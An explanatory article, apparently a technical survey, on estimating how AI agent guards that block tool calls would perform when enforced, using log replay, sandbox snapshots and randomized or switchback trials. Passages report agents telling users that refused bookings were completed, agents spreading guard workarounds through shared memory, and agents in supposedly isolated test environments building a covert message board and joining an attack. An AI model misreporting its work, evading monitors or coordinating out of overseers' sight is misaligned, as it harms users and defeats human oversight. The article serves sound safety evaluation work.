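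$$m\,p - c\,(1-p) \geq \Gamma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \geq \frac{c+\Gamma}{c+m}.$$

Here Γ is the expected later loss after a block minus the expected later loss after allowing the action. With c = 1 and m = 24, the threshold is 4% when Γ is zero. If refusals lead to workarounds that add a loss of 2 on average, Γ is 2 and the threshold rises to 12%. If allowing the action tends to lead to more damage later than blocking it, Γ is negative and the threshold falls.

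Γ can differ from step to step, so a fixed threshold may be a poor choice for a retry guard. In a retry model that Ray solved exactly, and that allowed 5% of episodes to be unsafe, the best fixed thresholds had a cost of 1.137, compared with 0.551 for a guard that used the full history. The model has only two steps and its numbers are invented, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real agents.

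### Two retry guards on one log

The fullest test of these ideas is the experiment from the opening section. Zhao and colleagues compared two retry guards on one log of 7,200 episodes. Both guards used the same monitor with different thresholds, and both allowed two retries. The researchers also ran both guards live on the same 7,200 tasks, so they could check every forecast against what the agents did.

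| Harm rate according to | Looser guard | Stricter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Refusals counted as stops | 24.5% (4.3 points too low) | 10.0% (6.5 too low) |
| Refused calls deleted, the rest kept | 31.1% (2.3 too high) | 19.0% (2.5 too high) |
| Guard ignored | 34.5% (5.7 too high) | 34.5% (17.9 too high) |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The stricter guard would have refused nothing in 4,271 of the 7,200 episodes, and 387 of those were harmful. It would have refused at least one call in the other 2,929. In 92 of these, the first refusal came at the last permitted step, and 23 of the 92 were already harmful. In the remaining 2,837, the agent could have carried on after the refusal. The lower bound counts only harm that the agent did before any refusal. The upper bound assumes that all 2,837 ended in harm, which gives 387 + 23 + 2,837 = 3,247 harmful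 episodes, or 45.1%. The rate for the unguarded system was 34.5%, so the log alone cannot rule out that the stricter guard would have increased harm by nearly a third.

The experiment's approval rule required harm of at most 25% and task success of at least 37%, with a 95% confidence bound on each. In the live runs, the stricter guard passed and the looser one failed. The bounds from the log were too wide to show whether either guard met the rule.

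If the team had counted refusals as stops and ignored the forecasts' confidence bounds, it would have reversed both decisions, passing the looser guard and rejecting the stricter one. The stricter guard's task success was forecast at 33.4%, but its live success was at least 39% even at the lower confidence bound. If the team had applied the bounds to the forecasts, it would have correctly rejected the looser guard but still wrongly rejected the stricter one, which cut harm by half.

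Deleting the refused calls led to the right decision for both guards. But Zhao and colleagues chose that method after seeing the live results, and its forecasts still overestimated harm by more than two percentage points. With a limit of 18% instead of 25%, the method would have wrongly rejected the stricter guard.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of p, the share of open episodes that ended in harm. The gap between the lower bound and the rate Zhao and colleagues found by continuing the open episodes implies that p is about 35% for the looser guard and 17% for the stricter one. The looser guard acts only on the riskiest calls, and the agents that make those calls are apparently more likely to do harm afterwards. A team therefore can't measure p at one threshold and use it at another.

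### Continuing from snapshots

Only the open episodes need new evidence. Zhao and colleagues had saved a snapshot of the sandbox before every call whose risk score passed a low cut-off. For each guard, they restored the snapshot from before the first call it would have refused in an open episode and rebuilt the agent's conversation from the log. They then returned a refusal and let the agent carry on with the guard enforcing. They used the log for the other episodes.

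The method forecast harm rates of 27.9% for the looser guard and 15.8% for the stricter one, against 28.8% and 16.5% in the live runs. Zhao and colleagues had fixed these forecasts before reading the live results, and both were within their margin of 1.5 percentage points. The approval rule gave the same decisions with the forecasts as with the live results. In two smaller tests, the method forecast 2.9% harm for a weaker bash agent, against 3.0% live, and 49.75% for an airline booking agent, against 49.8% live.

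In all four comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than forecast. For the two guards on the large log, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero, so the forecasts are probably a little low. A team whose forecast is within one percentage point of its limit should not rely on the method to decide.

#### Cost

The continuations took 31,706 agent calls, about 15% of the 204,875 needed to run both guards live on every task. That comparison overstates the saving, because a live test doesn't need 7,200 episodes per guard. Zhao and colleagues worked out afterwards that about 2,232 episodes per guard would have reached both decisions in at least 90% of random draws. A live test of that size would have taken twice as many calls as the continuations, but less than half as many as recording the log and running the continuations combined. The method therefore saves calls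 mainly when the log already exists, as it does after a log-only trial on real work.

The experiment also had to store 16,456 snapshots. They took up 441 GB, and each took about three seconds to make. Fewer would have been enough, because a guard with a fixed threshold can make its first refusal only at a call that scores higher than every earlier call. In the toy episode, no threshold would make the fourth call, at 0.30, the first refusal, because it comes after a call at 0.97. Saving snapshots only at calls that could be the first refusal under some threshold, and only where the log doesn't determine the outcome, would have reduced the total to 6,332 snapshots and 173 GB.

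Teams can also continue a random sample of the open episodes. Suppose a team continues 30 of the 100 open episodes in the earlier example, and 6 end in harm. The estimate of p is then 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%, so the harm rate is about 4% and probably between 2.8% and 5.9%. The 30 short runs would narrow the range for the harm rate from ten percentage points to about three.

So few runs are enough because they all go where the uncertainty is. Suppose the team's limit is 6% harm. The guard fails only if p is at least 40%, so the continuations have to distinguish 20% from 40%, whereas a live test has to distinguish a harm rate of 4% from one of 6%. Zhao and colleagues give a lower limit on the average number of continuations that a reliable test needs,

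$$n \geq \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\,\bar p)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where α is the greatest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe guard, 1 − β is the required chance of approving this one, and p̄ is the value of p at which the guard would reach the limit. With α at 5% and 1 − β at 90%, the formula gives 26 continuations. The corresponding formula for live testing gives about 600 episodes. Both are minimums, and the first treats the harm rate in the other 900 episodes as known.

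#### Faithful restoration

A continuation is informative only if the restored agent behaves as it would have in the original episode. That requires the same files, conversation, running processes, and remaining budget of steps and tokens. In an early attempt by Zhao and colleagues, all ten trial restorations from later steps failed their checks. The researchers could then continue only episodes in which the guard refused the first call, because those episodes needed only a fresh start. Snapshots made after that attempt passed, but the checks covered only the file tree.

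Another of their experiments suggests how much a wrong starting point can skew the results. One agent worked in a sandbox for a few steps, then a second agent took over. The second agent did harm in 11.5% of live runs. The rate was about 12% when the researchers started that agent from a snapshot of the handover, but 17.8% when they started it in a clean workspace.

Let γ be the largest difference in any outcome's probability between a restored episode and a live one. If a share m of all episodes is open, restoration error can shift the estimated harm rate by at most mγ. In the example, m is 10% and the guard is two percentage points below its limit. With γ at 10 percentage points, the p̄ to use in the formula falls from 40% to 30%, and the minimum number of continuations rises from 26 to about 92. With γ at 20 points, the error could account for the entire gap, so no number of continuations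 would be enough. A team can't easily measure γ without running some live episodes for comparison.

The continuation also has to begin with the exact refusal the guard will send. In the task-state study by Zhang, Kweon and Han, the gate at first notified the agent of a refused booking only on the next turn. By then, the smallest agent had told the user that 70 of 86 refused bookings were completed. When the gate notified the agent in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases, although the same calls were at issue.

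#### One continuation or several

One continuation per episode is enough to estimate an average over thousands of episodes, but not to decide whether a particular refusal was a good idea. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tool-use tasks and tried every type of action permitted at each one: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task on its own, once for each action, which produced 3,115 outcomes.

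Liu and colleagues prove that rankings learned from single runs can disagree with the actions' average values. Suppose refusing a call leads to success 60% of the time and allowing it 50% of the time. If a team tries each once, allowing the call will look better in 20% of cases and the two will tie in half. Repeated runs reduce this error, but a team that counts which action does better more often can still pick the one that is worse on average. For example, refusing may save a few minutes in nine runs out of ten and lose a day's work in the tenth.

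They also imposed one action in each branch and then left the agent alone, which doesn't suit a guard trial because an enforcing guard may refuse again. Zhao and colleagues kept the guard enforcing until the end of each continuation, which is the right way to forecast enforcement.

#### Limits of the evidence

The results for retry guards come from one preprint, which tested agents of 14 and 27 billion parameters from a single model family in a bash sandbox and a simulated airline. In production, many episodes can't be continued because the agent has sent emails, charged cards or talked to a customer who has since left. A team can restore a copy of its own database and replace the customer with a simulated one, but the forecast then depends partly on how realistic the simulation is. The bounds still apply to episodes the team can't restore.

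### Runs with the guard on and off

Some researchers compare complete runs with and without a guard instead of using logs. This doesn't require snapshots, and the results include how the agent responds to refusals. Their findings range from large reductions in harm to no clear benefit.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two agents on 90 customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents change flight bookings and shop orders in a simulated database. The guard was a language model that checked the evidence before each change. Im compared four settings over 2,160 episodes: no guard, a guard that recorded its objections but let the change go ahead (log-only mode, though the paper uses a different name), a guard that asked the agent to try again up to twice before letting it proceed, and a guard that blocked the change if the retries failed.

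Without a guard, the agents made a change that the task required them to refuse in 11.1% of episodes, nearly all in the airline tasks. The blocking guard did not significantly reduce this rate. It did best with the smaller agent on airline tasks, where 11 paired episodes had a forbidden change only without the guard and 4 only with it. The guard seemed to make the larger agent worse on shop orders, where the agent handled the change correctly only without the guard in 17 pairs and only with it in 4. That difference was also not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

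Im traced two of the failures to gaps in the evidence the guard received. The guard received only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one episode the order's status came at character 950. The guard rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that the conversation did not confirm the status, and then ended the episode. In the other episode, the text the guard received no longer included the step in which the customer proved their identity. After three rejections, the agent closed the conversation without making the change, and the system recorded the episode as completed, with no block. A log-only trial would have revealed the mistaken verdicts, but not that the agent would abandon the task because of them.

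Im did not repair the guard and test it again, so the study doesn't show what a sound guard would have achieved. Zhang, Kweon and Han had better results on the same airline tasks with a gate built from the airline's written policy. Their 235-billion-parameter agent completed 54% of tasks with the gate and 39% without it, and the share of episodes with a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%. The agent completed 52% when it saw the same policy state without enforcement, so much of the gain may have come from information rather than from blocking. The gate made no difference to a smaller agent, which rarely attempted changes that the gate could catch.

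The gate did harm when its verdicts were often wrong. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text when a planned action was due, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, even though 17 of those choices were correct. The smaller agent's score fell from 63% to 55%. Labeling a sample of the verdicts in log-only mode would have exposed the high share of false blocks before enforcement.

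*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard for agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys in simulation. The paper counts a harmless episode as a false positive if the guard refuses any call in it. A log-only trial can count these false positives exactly, even for a retry guard, under the same conditions as replay, because the first refusal depends only on what came before it. The measure is strict for long episodes, since a guard that wrongly blocks 0.35% of harmless calls would refuse at least one call in about 13% of harmless 40-call episodes if its errors were independent.

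An episode can still succeed after the guard refuses a call. Kekatos and colleagues report that a planner with no knowledge of the policy reached a forbidden state in most missions without the guard and in none with it. Four out of five episodes with a refusal still reached a permitted outcome. An agent that is rightly refused can often find a legitimate alternative. Recovery may be harder after a false block, because the refused call may have been the only legitimate way to do the task.

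Ray's own runs show how much a guard can disrupt an agent's work while reducing harm. The agent worked on tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the material it read, with 949 episodes in each condition. One guard cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Another blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged, but successful attacks fell only to 3.2%, which was not a significant reduction.

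Ray compared 389 tasks with and without each guard. With the stricter guard, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guard was off and 5 only when it was on. With the more lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the guard on as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of them may be due to chance, because an agent can behave differently in two runs of the same task. Im ran 50 airline tasks in two set-ups with the same model and seed and no active guard, and 14 tasks succeeded in only one set-up. A team that pairs guarded and unguarded runs should therefore run the unguarded system twice to measure how many outcomes change between runs without the guard.

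## When one decision affects other episodes, users or attackers

Replay treats each recorded episode separately and changes only those the guard would have stopped. Suppose one coding agent writes a configuration file that another agent, working on a different task in the same repository, reads later. In log-only mode, both agents finish. If an enforcing guard wrongly stopped the first agent before it wrote the file, the second might fail too, although it did nothing the guard would flag. Replay would then count one lost task instead of two.

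Statisticians call it *interference* when a decision in one episode changes what happens in another. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates this with breastfeeding and the weight of babies. How one baby is fed normally doesn't affect another baby's weight, but in crowded homes it might, because babies who were not breastfed may have weaker immunity and spread infections.

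For a guard, write Y_i(d, d′) for the outcome of episode i, where d is 1 if the guard enforces in that episode and 0 if it only logs, and d′ is the same for all other episodes. The effect of switching enforcement on everywhere is

$$Y_i(1,1)-Y_i(0,0)=\underbrace{Y_i(1,0)-Y_i(0,0)}_{\text{effect of decisions in } i}+\underbrace{Y_i(1,1)-Y_i(1,0)}_{\text{spillover from other episodes}}.$$

Replay of a stopping guard estimates how decisions in an episode affect that episode, and assumes they don't affect others. A log-only trial can't test that assumption, because the guard blocks nothing. If decisions do affect other episodes, the share of episodes with a changed decision no longer limits the effect of enforcement. A guard that changes decisions in 2% of episodes can still alter outcomes in the other 98%.

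### Shared memory, files and budgets

Agents can come to depend on each other without anyone planning it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store where they could save values under names. Two agents each had the input for half of a calculation and needed the other half to answer. The prompts described the store as scratch space for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Both agents in the pair answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the test independently. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded.

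The study didn't test a guard, but suppose one would have ended one agent's episode in each of the 49 successful pairs, before that agent saved its half. Enforcement would lose 98 answers, rather than the 49 counted in replay, because each stopped agent's partner would lack a number it needed.

A small change in the prompt can create or remove this dependence. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50. A team therefore can't assume that agents that were independent before a prompt edit are still independent after it.

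Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of inherited files in the relay experiment mentioned earlier, in which a second agent continued in the first one's workspace. The first agent had up to seven steps. The second had up to eight and no memory of the first one's conversation. Over 1,600 combinations of task and random seed, the second agent did harm in 11.5% of runs in the live relay and 17.8% of runs from a clean workspace, a gap of 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.8). When the second agent started from a snapshot of the workspace that the first agent had left when running alone, the rate was 11.8–11.9%, which matched the live rate within the three-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

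Zhao and colleagues did not test a guard in the relay, but one that stopped first agents would change what second agents inherit. If it stopped 20% of first agents before they had changed any files, and their successors then behaved as they did from a clean start, harm by second agents would rise by about 1.3 points, and replay would not show the increase. In other settings, where the first agent tends to leave a dangerous script behind, stopping it early could protect its successors.

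Both agents did harm in 8.5% of relays, more than four times the 1.95% expected from multiplying their separate rates. Interference does not explain all of this overlap, because a risky task can lead both agents into the same violation. But a team that assumed independence would overestimate the share of relays with any harm, at 26.5% instead of 19.9%. If the two agents' logs could not be linked, they would show only that the joint rate was between zero and 11.5%. Recording each task's risk class narrows the range to between 3.1% and 11.5%, and linking the two agents' episodes gives the joint rate directly.

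Episodes can also affect each other through actions that finish late. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed tool calls in 200 pairs of runs. The first run in each pair asked a shared service to save a value, and the second began with fresh task files. In all 150 pairs where the service applied the change after a delay, the change overwrote the value used to score the second run. No pair was affected when each run saved under its own key, or when a reset waited for the pending change to finish. The researchers chose the delays, so 150 out of 200 is not an estimate of how common the problem is, but the results show that cleaning a workspace between episodes may not keep the episodes separate.

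Shared budgets create a less visible link between episodes. Suppose ten agents share $10,000 a week for cloud servers. In the log, one agent makes a flagged purchase of $7,000 on Monday, and by Thursday three legitimate requests fail for lack of money. Enforcement would have blocked the purchase and left enough for the three requests. Replay still counts them as failures, so it understates the guard's benefit. But with the purchase blocked, the money could equally have paid for a harmful purchase that the guard misses. Online advertising has the same difficulty, because advertisers have limited budgets. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert, 2016) found that experiments on the systems that ration these budgets can be badly biased, and that giving each version under test its own budget substantially reduced the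 bias.

### Users who restart a stopped task

A person whose task stops halfway will often start it again. In log-only mode the guard stops no tasks, so the log has no such restarts. Enforcement would add episodes to the traffic, many of them from the tasks the guard was most likely to flag.

In the earlier example of 10,000 episodes, replay found that a stopping guard would end 120 of them, 90 of which were harmless, and prevent 18 harms. Suppose users restart a stopped task with probability s each time, and the guard stops a restarted run with probability f. The share of stopped tasks that eventually get past the guard is

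$$\frac{s(1-f)}{1-sf}.$$

If s is 80% and f is 50%, that share is two thirds. If a run that gets past the guard ends as it did in the log, the forecast changes as follows.

| | Replay | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 120 | 200 |
| Harmless tasks that stay stopped | 90 | 30 |
| Harms prevented | 18 | 6 |

Restarts reduce the harm from false blocks, but they also undo most of the protection. The team can include restarts in the outcome it declares for a stop if it has rough estimates of s and f. The log may help with s because it shows how often users restart after a crash or a timeout, but people may behave differently after a refusal, especially if the message tells them which part of the request to reword. The team can estimate f by rerunning some flagged tasks in a test environment.

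### Attackers who learn from a block

An attacker whose charge goes through has no reason to change anything. Suppose thieves control 100 stolen accounts at a payment company, and each account makes ten charges of $50. A new guard in log-only mode flags every charge, so the log contains 1,000 would-block verdicts and $50,000 in fraudulent charges.

Suppose that under enforcement the company closes an account at its first block. This produces 100 blocks, and the other 900 charges never take place. If the thieves give up, the company saves the whole $50,000. But if a share r of them move to other accounts that the guard doesn't recognize, and take the same amount there, the saving is

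$$(1-r)\times \$50{,}000.$$

| Share of thieves who move | Blocks | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 100 | $35,000 |
| 60% | 100 | $20,000 |
| 100% | 100 | $0 |

The log would be identical in all four cases, with the guard's precision and recall both at 100%.

The guard may catch some of the thieves again. If it recognizes each new account with probability q, and a blocked thief always moves on with probability r, the saving becomes

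$$\frac{1-r}{1-rq}\times \$50{,}000.$$

With r at 60% and q at 50%, the company saves about $28,600 and makes about 143 blocks. It may be able to estimate r by checking whether devices or delivery addresses from accounts it closed under older rules appear on new accounts in the following weeks. That estimate is a minimum, because careful thieves don't reuse either.

Blocks also help attackers work out the rule. Suppose the guard blocks charges above a secret limit between $0 and $1,024. A thief who tries $512 and then keeps halving the remaining range can find the limit to the nearest dollar in ten attempts, and can then stay just below it. In log-only mode, all ten charges would succeed and the thief would learn nothing about the limit. A retry guard lets the thief make all ten attempts in one episode, but if each block closes the account, the search uses up about five accounts on average.

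Enforcement can also save more than an estimate from the log would predict. If word spreads that the company closes stolen accounts at the first charge, some thieves will choose another target. The log contains these thieves' charges, but no evidence that enforcement would deter them.

### Agents that know about the guard

An agent may know about a guard before the guard has blocked anything in its episode, either from the prompt or from a note that an earlier agent left in shared memory. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report about an agent that left instructions and files which agents in later test runs found and used. A note that deletions get blocked unless they go through a script would spread a workaround in the same way.

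Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of announcing a guard in the prompt. They ran each of 400 combinations of task and seed three times, once with no guard enforcing, once with a stopping guard that the prompt didn't mention, and once with the same guard announced in the prompt. The unannounced guard stopped 153 of the 400 episodes and the announced one stopped 181. Replay had predicted the unannounced guard's stop rate well but underestimated the announced guard's rate by 7.25 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.2).

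The agents that were told about the guard ran into it more often, so the announcement did not make them more careful in this test. The reason is unclear, because Zhao and colleagues tried only one wording and any extra text in the prompt might have changed the agents' behavior. Ten of the 400 episodes were harmful in each of the three conditions, which is too few to show whether the announcement or the guard itself affected harm.

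If a team plans to tell agents about the guard, it can put the same announcement in the prompt during the log-only trial. This largely solves the problem for a stopping guard, because the agent reads the same text and receives the same results as it would under enforcement until the first would-block verdict, and replay uses nothing after that point. The team also has to keep agents from learning through shared memory that the announced guard never blocks.

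### Replaying data that earlier decisions shaped

Network engineers have studied how inaccurate replay can be when a system's decisions affect the recorded data. Video players choose a picture quality for every few seconds of video. To test a new way of choosing, engineers commonly use the download speeds recorded in past sessions to calculate how often the video would have stalled. This assumes that the speeds would have been the same at any quality. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *exogenous trace* assumption and shows that it fails. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a player that downloads small, low-quality pieces may record a lower speed than one that downloads larger pieces on the same line.

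The study used more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a research streaming service that randomly assigns each session one of five algorithms. For each algorithm, it predicted the stall rate (the share of time viewers spent waiting) using only sessions from the other four.

| Method | Error in predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded speeds | 49–68% |
| Standard machine-learning model | 29–187% |
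| CausalSim | 2–28% |

CausalSim separates the hidden state of the connection, u, from the player's choice, a. The recorded speed m depends on both:

$$m_t = F(a_t, u_t).$$

The method assumes that u doesn't react to the player's choices. Random assignment gives every algorithm the same mix of connections, so systematic differences in speed must come from the choices. In the simplest case, suppose that low quality averages 3 megabits per second and high quality averages 6 across the same mix. A session recorded at 4 with low quality would then have run at 8 with high quality. The full method replaces this ratio with neural networks and needs data from several sufficiently different algorithms.

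The bias can reverse a decision. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to retune an existing algorithm and tested it on Puffer. Ordinary replay predicted that the retuned algorithm would stall 1.34 times as much as a standard competitor, but in live use it stalled about 0.7 times as much.

A team can't apply this correction to an ordinary log-only trial, because every flagged action in the log received the same treatment. The team would need data from different guards enforcing on randomly chosen traffic. Attackers are a harder problem, because the method requires hidden conditions that the decisions don't affect, such as a cable's capacity when a video player chooses a lower quality. An attacker may change plans after being blocked, which would violate that requirement.

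### Retraining on data the guard has shaped

Many teams retrain their guards on recent traffic. Suppose a fraud guard blocks 1,000 large charges from new devices, 400 of which are fraudulent. The blocked charges never go through, so no customer disputes them. If the team adds them to the training data as undisputed charges, their apparent fraud rate is 0% instead of 40%. The retrained guard would let such charges through, customers would dispute the fraudulent ones, and the next round of training would make the guard block them again. Dropping the blocked charges avoids the false labels but leaves the new guard without recent examples of the fraud it has to catch.

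Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they later meet. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on those data:

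$$PR(\theta)=E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,].$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model, but a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

Their simplest example, a biased coin, works equally well as a loan. Let X be +1 for risky applicants and −1 for safe ones. The model predicts a default rate of ½ + θX, and the true rate is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. Take μ and ε both as 0.2. In log-only mode the predictions affect nobody, the true rates are 70% and 30%, and the best model has θ = 0.2. When the bank uses that model, the rates move to 74% and 26%. Retraining then gives θ = 0.24, followed by 0.248, and settles at the stable value

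$$\theta=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}=0.25.$$

The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. A model with this value exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes the outcomes further apart and makes them easier to predict. Its average error is lower, but more of the risky applicants default. Low error on the data a model produces therefore doesn't show that its decisions are good.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A guard with a hard threshold could easily violate the last condition, since lowering a limit from $500 to $499 might make every thief who charges exactly $500 switch to a different amount. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative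 Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however the data change in response to the model, but a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) points out that repeated deployments can also compound the effects.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a model that is never deployed causes no shift in the data, but its developers also give up the chance of reaching a stable point. The log-only record may therefore be the last large sample that the new guard hasn't shaped, so it is worth keeping for later training and tests.

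### Signs of interference in the log

Before trusting a replay, a team can look for links between episodes. The easiest check is whether flags cluster by account, user or workspace. If a guard flagged 1% of charges at random and every account made ten charges, only about 9% of flagged charges would share an account with another flag. In the stolen-account example, all flagged charges do. Clustering shows where a single block could prevent or change many later episodes, but it doesn't prove interference, since one careless user can set off many flags in unrelated tasks.

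Other signs are more direct:

- one episode writes a file, memory entry or database record that another reads;
- requests fail because other episodes have used up a budget or rate limit;
- users start the same task again soon after a failure;
- new accounts appear with the device or address of an account that an older rule closed.

A shared record shows that interference is possible, but not that it changed anything. In one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two agents used the same name for their results. One agent found the other's number, 77, under that name, judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. Changing the order of the episodes is a stronger test. When Casheekar and Tangirala ran the affected episode in each pair first, all 150 changes disappeared. A team can rerun a sample of linked episodes in both orders in a test environment and compare the outcomes.

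Casheekar and Tangirala advise evaluators to model the links between runs or count connected runs as one unit. Vaccine researchers similarly assume that people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups, a simplification that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls *partial interference*. For a guard trial, the group might be an account, a workspace or a customer. If 10,000 episodes come from 50 workspaces, the confidence interval should be based on 50 units.

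Grouping corrects the interval, but the logs still don't show what would have happened under enforcement. A cautious team can treat the outcome of every later episode in an affected group as unknown. In the earlier example, replay gave 32 harmful episodes in 10,000. If 600 harmless episodes ran later in the same workspaces as the stopped ones, the harm rate under enforcement could be anywhere from 0.3% to 6.3%. To narrow that range, the team would need to enforce the guard in some groups or periods and not in others.

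The groups also have to follow the actual links, which may differ from those the designers intended. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents in test environments meant to be isolated. The agents found traces of each other in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Treating each environment as a separate group would have meant counting these agents as independent.

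## Enforcing on a random part of the traffic

A log-only trial can't show how agents respond to refusals, what follows a stop, or how a block in one episode affects others. A team can observe all of this by enforcing the guard on a random part of the traffic and leaving it in log-only mode on the rest. Statisticians call the two parts *arms*. Chance decides which tasks, users and attackers go into each arm, so the arms differ systematically only in whether the guard's verdicts take effect. If the team instead enforced first on customers who had asked for more protection, as a staged rollout might, that arm could have less harm simply because those customers are more careful.

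Unlike replay, a live trial exposes users to the risk that the team wants to assess, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues start from logs. For a stopping guard whose episodes don't affect each other, replay already shows most of what a live trial would, and the trial mainly checks the outcome the team declared for a stop. A live trial is more useful when the team can't continue a retry guard's episodes from snapshots, or when episodes affect each other.

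### What one coin flip covers

The team can decide at random whether to enforce the guard on each flagged call, or make one random choice for a whole episode, account, workspace or day of traffic.

| One flip per | Effects the comparison includes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged call | The agent's next step after a refusal | Long episodes mix blocked and allowed calls |
| Episode | Everything later in the same episode | Restarts and shared files cross between the arms |
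| Account | Restarts, and what the user learns from blocks | Fewer units, and attackers can open new accounts |
| Workspace | Files and memory that agents there share | Usually fewer units still |
| Time period | Effects that spread through the whole system | Very few units, and some effects outlast the period |

Deciding at random for each call whether to enforce is the easiest method to build and usually the worst choice for an agent. An agent that repeats a refused call gets a new coin flip each time, so at even odds it has an 87.5% chance of getting through within three attempts. A guard that the team would actually deploy would not let retries succeed by chance in this way.

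One flip per episode solves that problem but not the problem of restarts. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, that a stopping guard catches all of them, and that users restart a stopped task 80% of the time. Without enforcement, 1% of tasks would do harm. Each restart gets a new flip, so two thirds of the tasks that the guard stopped at first eventually run in the log-only arm. That arm then has about 833 harmful episodes instead of 500, a harm rate of 1.7%. Comparing the arms would therefore suggest that the guard prevents 1.7 percentage points of harm, when full enforcement would prevent one.

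With one flip per account, a restarted task stays in the same arm. The team can compute the flip from the account's identifier, so the result never changes during the trial. Flipping by account fails if users open second accounts or if agents from different accounts work on the same files. The best unit is generally the smallest one that contains the effects the team expects, because larger units leave fewer independent comparisons.

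### Switching enforcement on and off for everyone

Enforcing on some accounts can affect the others, for example when all agents draw on one budget. The team can then run a *switchback experiment*, switching enforcement on and off for the whole system at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how ride-hailing companies use this method to test new fares. Giving the new fares to only some drivers would change what the other drivers do, so the company alternates between the old and new fares across the whole city.

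The main difficulty is *carryover*, the effect of one period's setting on later periods. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most m periods and look for the design with the smallest worst-case error. Its coin flips are fair, and it has one flip every m periods, except that the first and last settings last twice as long. The estimate uses only periods in which the setting has been constant for long enough:

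$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}Y_t\left(\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{on from }t-m\text{ to }t]}{P(\text{on from }t-m\text{ to }t)}-\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{off from }t-m\text{ to }t]}{P(\text{off from }t-m\text{ to }t)}\right).$$

Here T is the number of periods and Y_t the outcome in period t, such as the harm rate on that day.

In a two-week guard trial with a carryover of one day, the team would flip a coin to choose the setting on day 1 and then daily from day 3 to day 13. A day counts only if the setting was the same the day before. Days 2 and 14 always count, and each of the eleven days between them has a 50% chance of counting, so on average the team can use seven or eight of the 14 days. Flipping more often would leave fewer usable days, and flipping less often would leave fewer independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues name high variance as one of the main challenges of the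 method, and with just twelve flips, a two-week trial will probably detect only large effects.

A simpler analysis discards the data from a fixed burn-in period after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies systems in which carryover fades exponentially. The error of an ordinary switchback in these systems shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, where T is the length of the trial, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a trial at least 1,000 times as long. With a suitable burn-in, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and the same reduction takes a trial somewhat more than 100 times as long.

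Both approaches work only if carryover ends. The effect of surge pricing in a city typically lasts an hour or two, but a thief who has worked out a guard's spending limit still knows it days later. Notes that agents leave in shared memory can last just as long. In such cases the system has already adapted to enforcement by the log-only days, so the comparison may miss much of the effect. Other experiments running at the same time, such as another team's test of a new system prompt, can also bias the result, and *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) separates this bias from the bias caused by carryover.

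### Comparing flagged episodes

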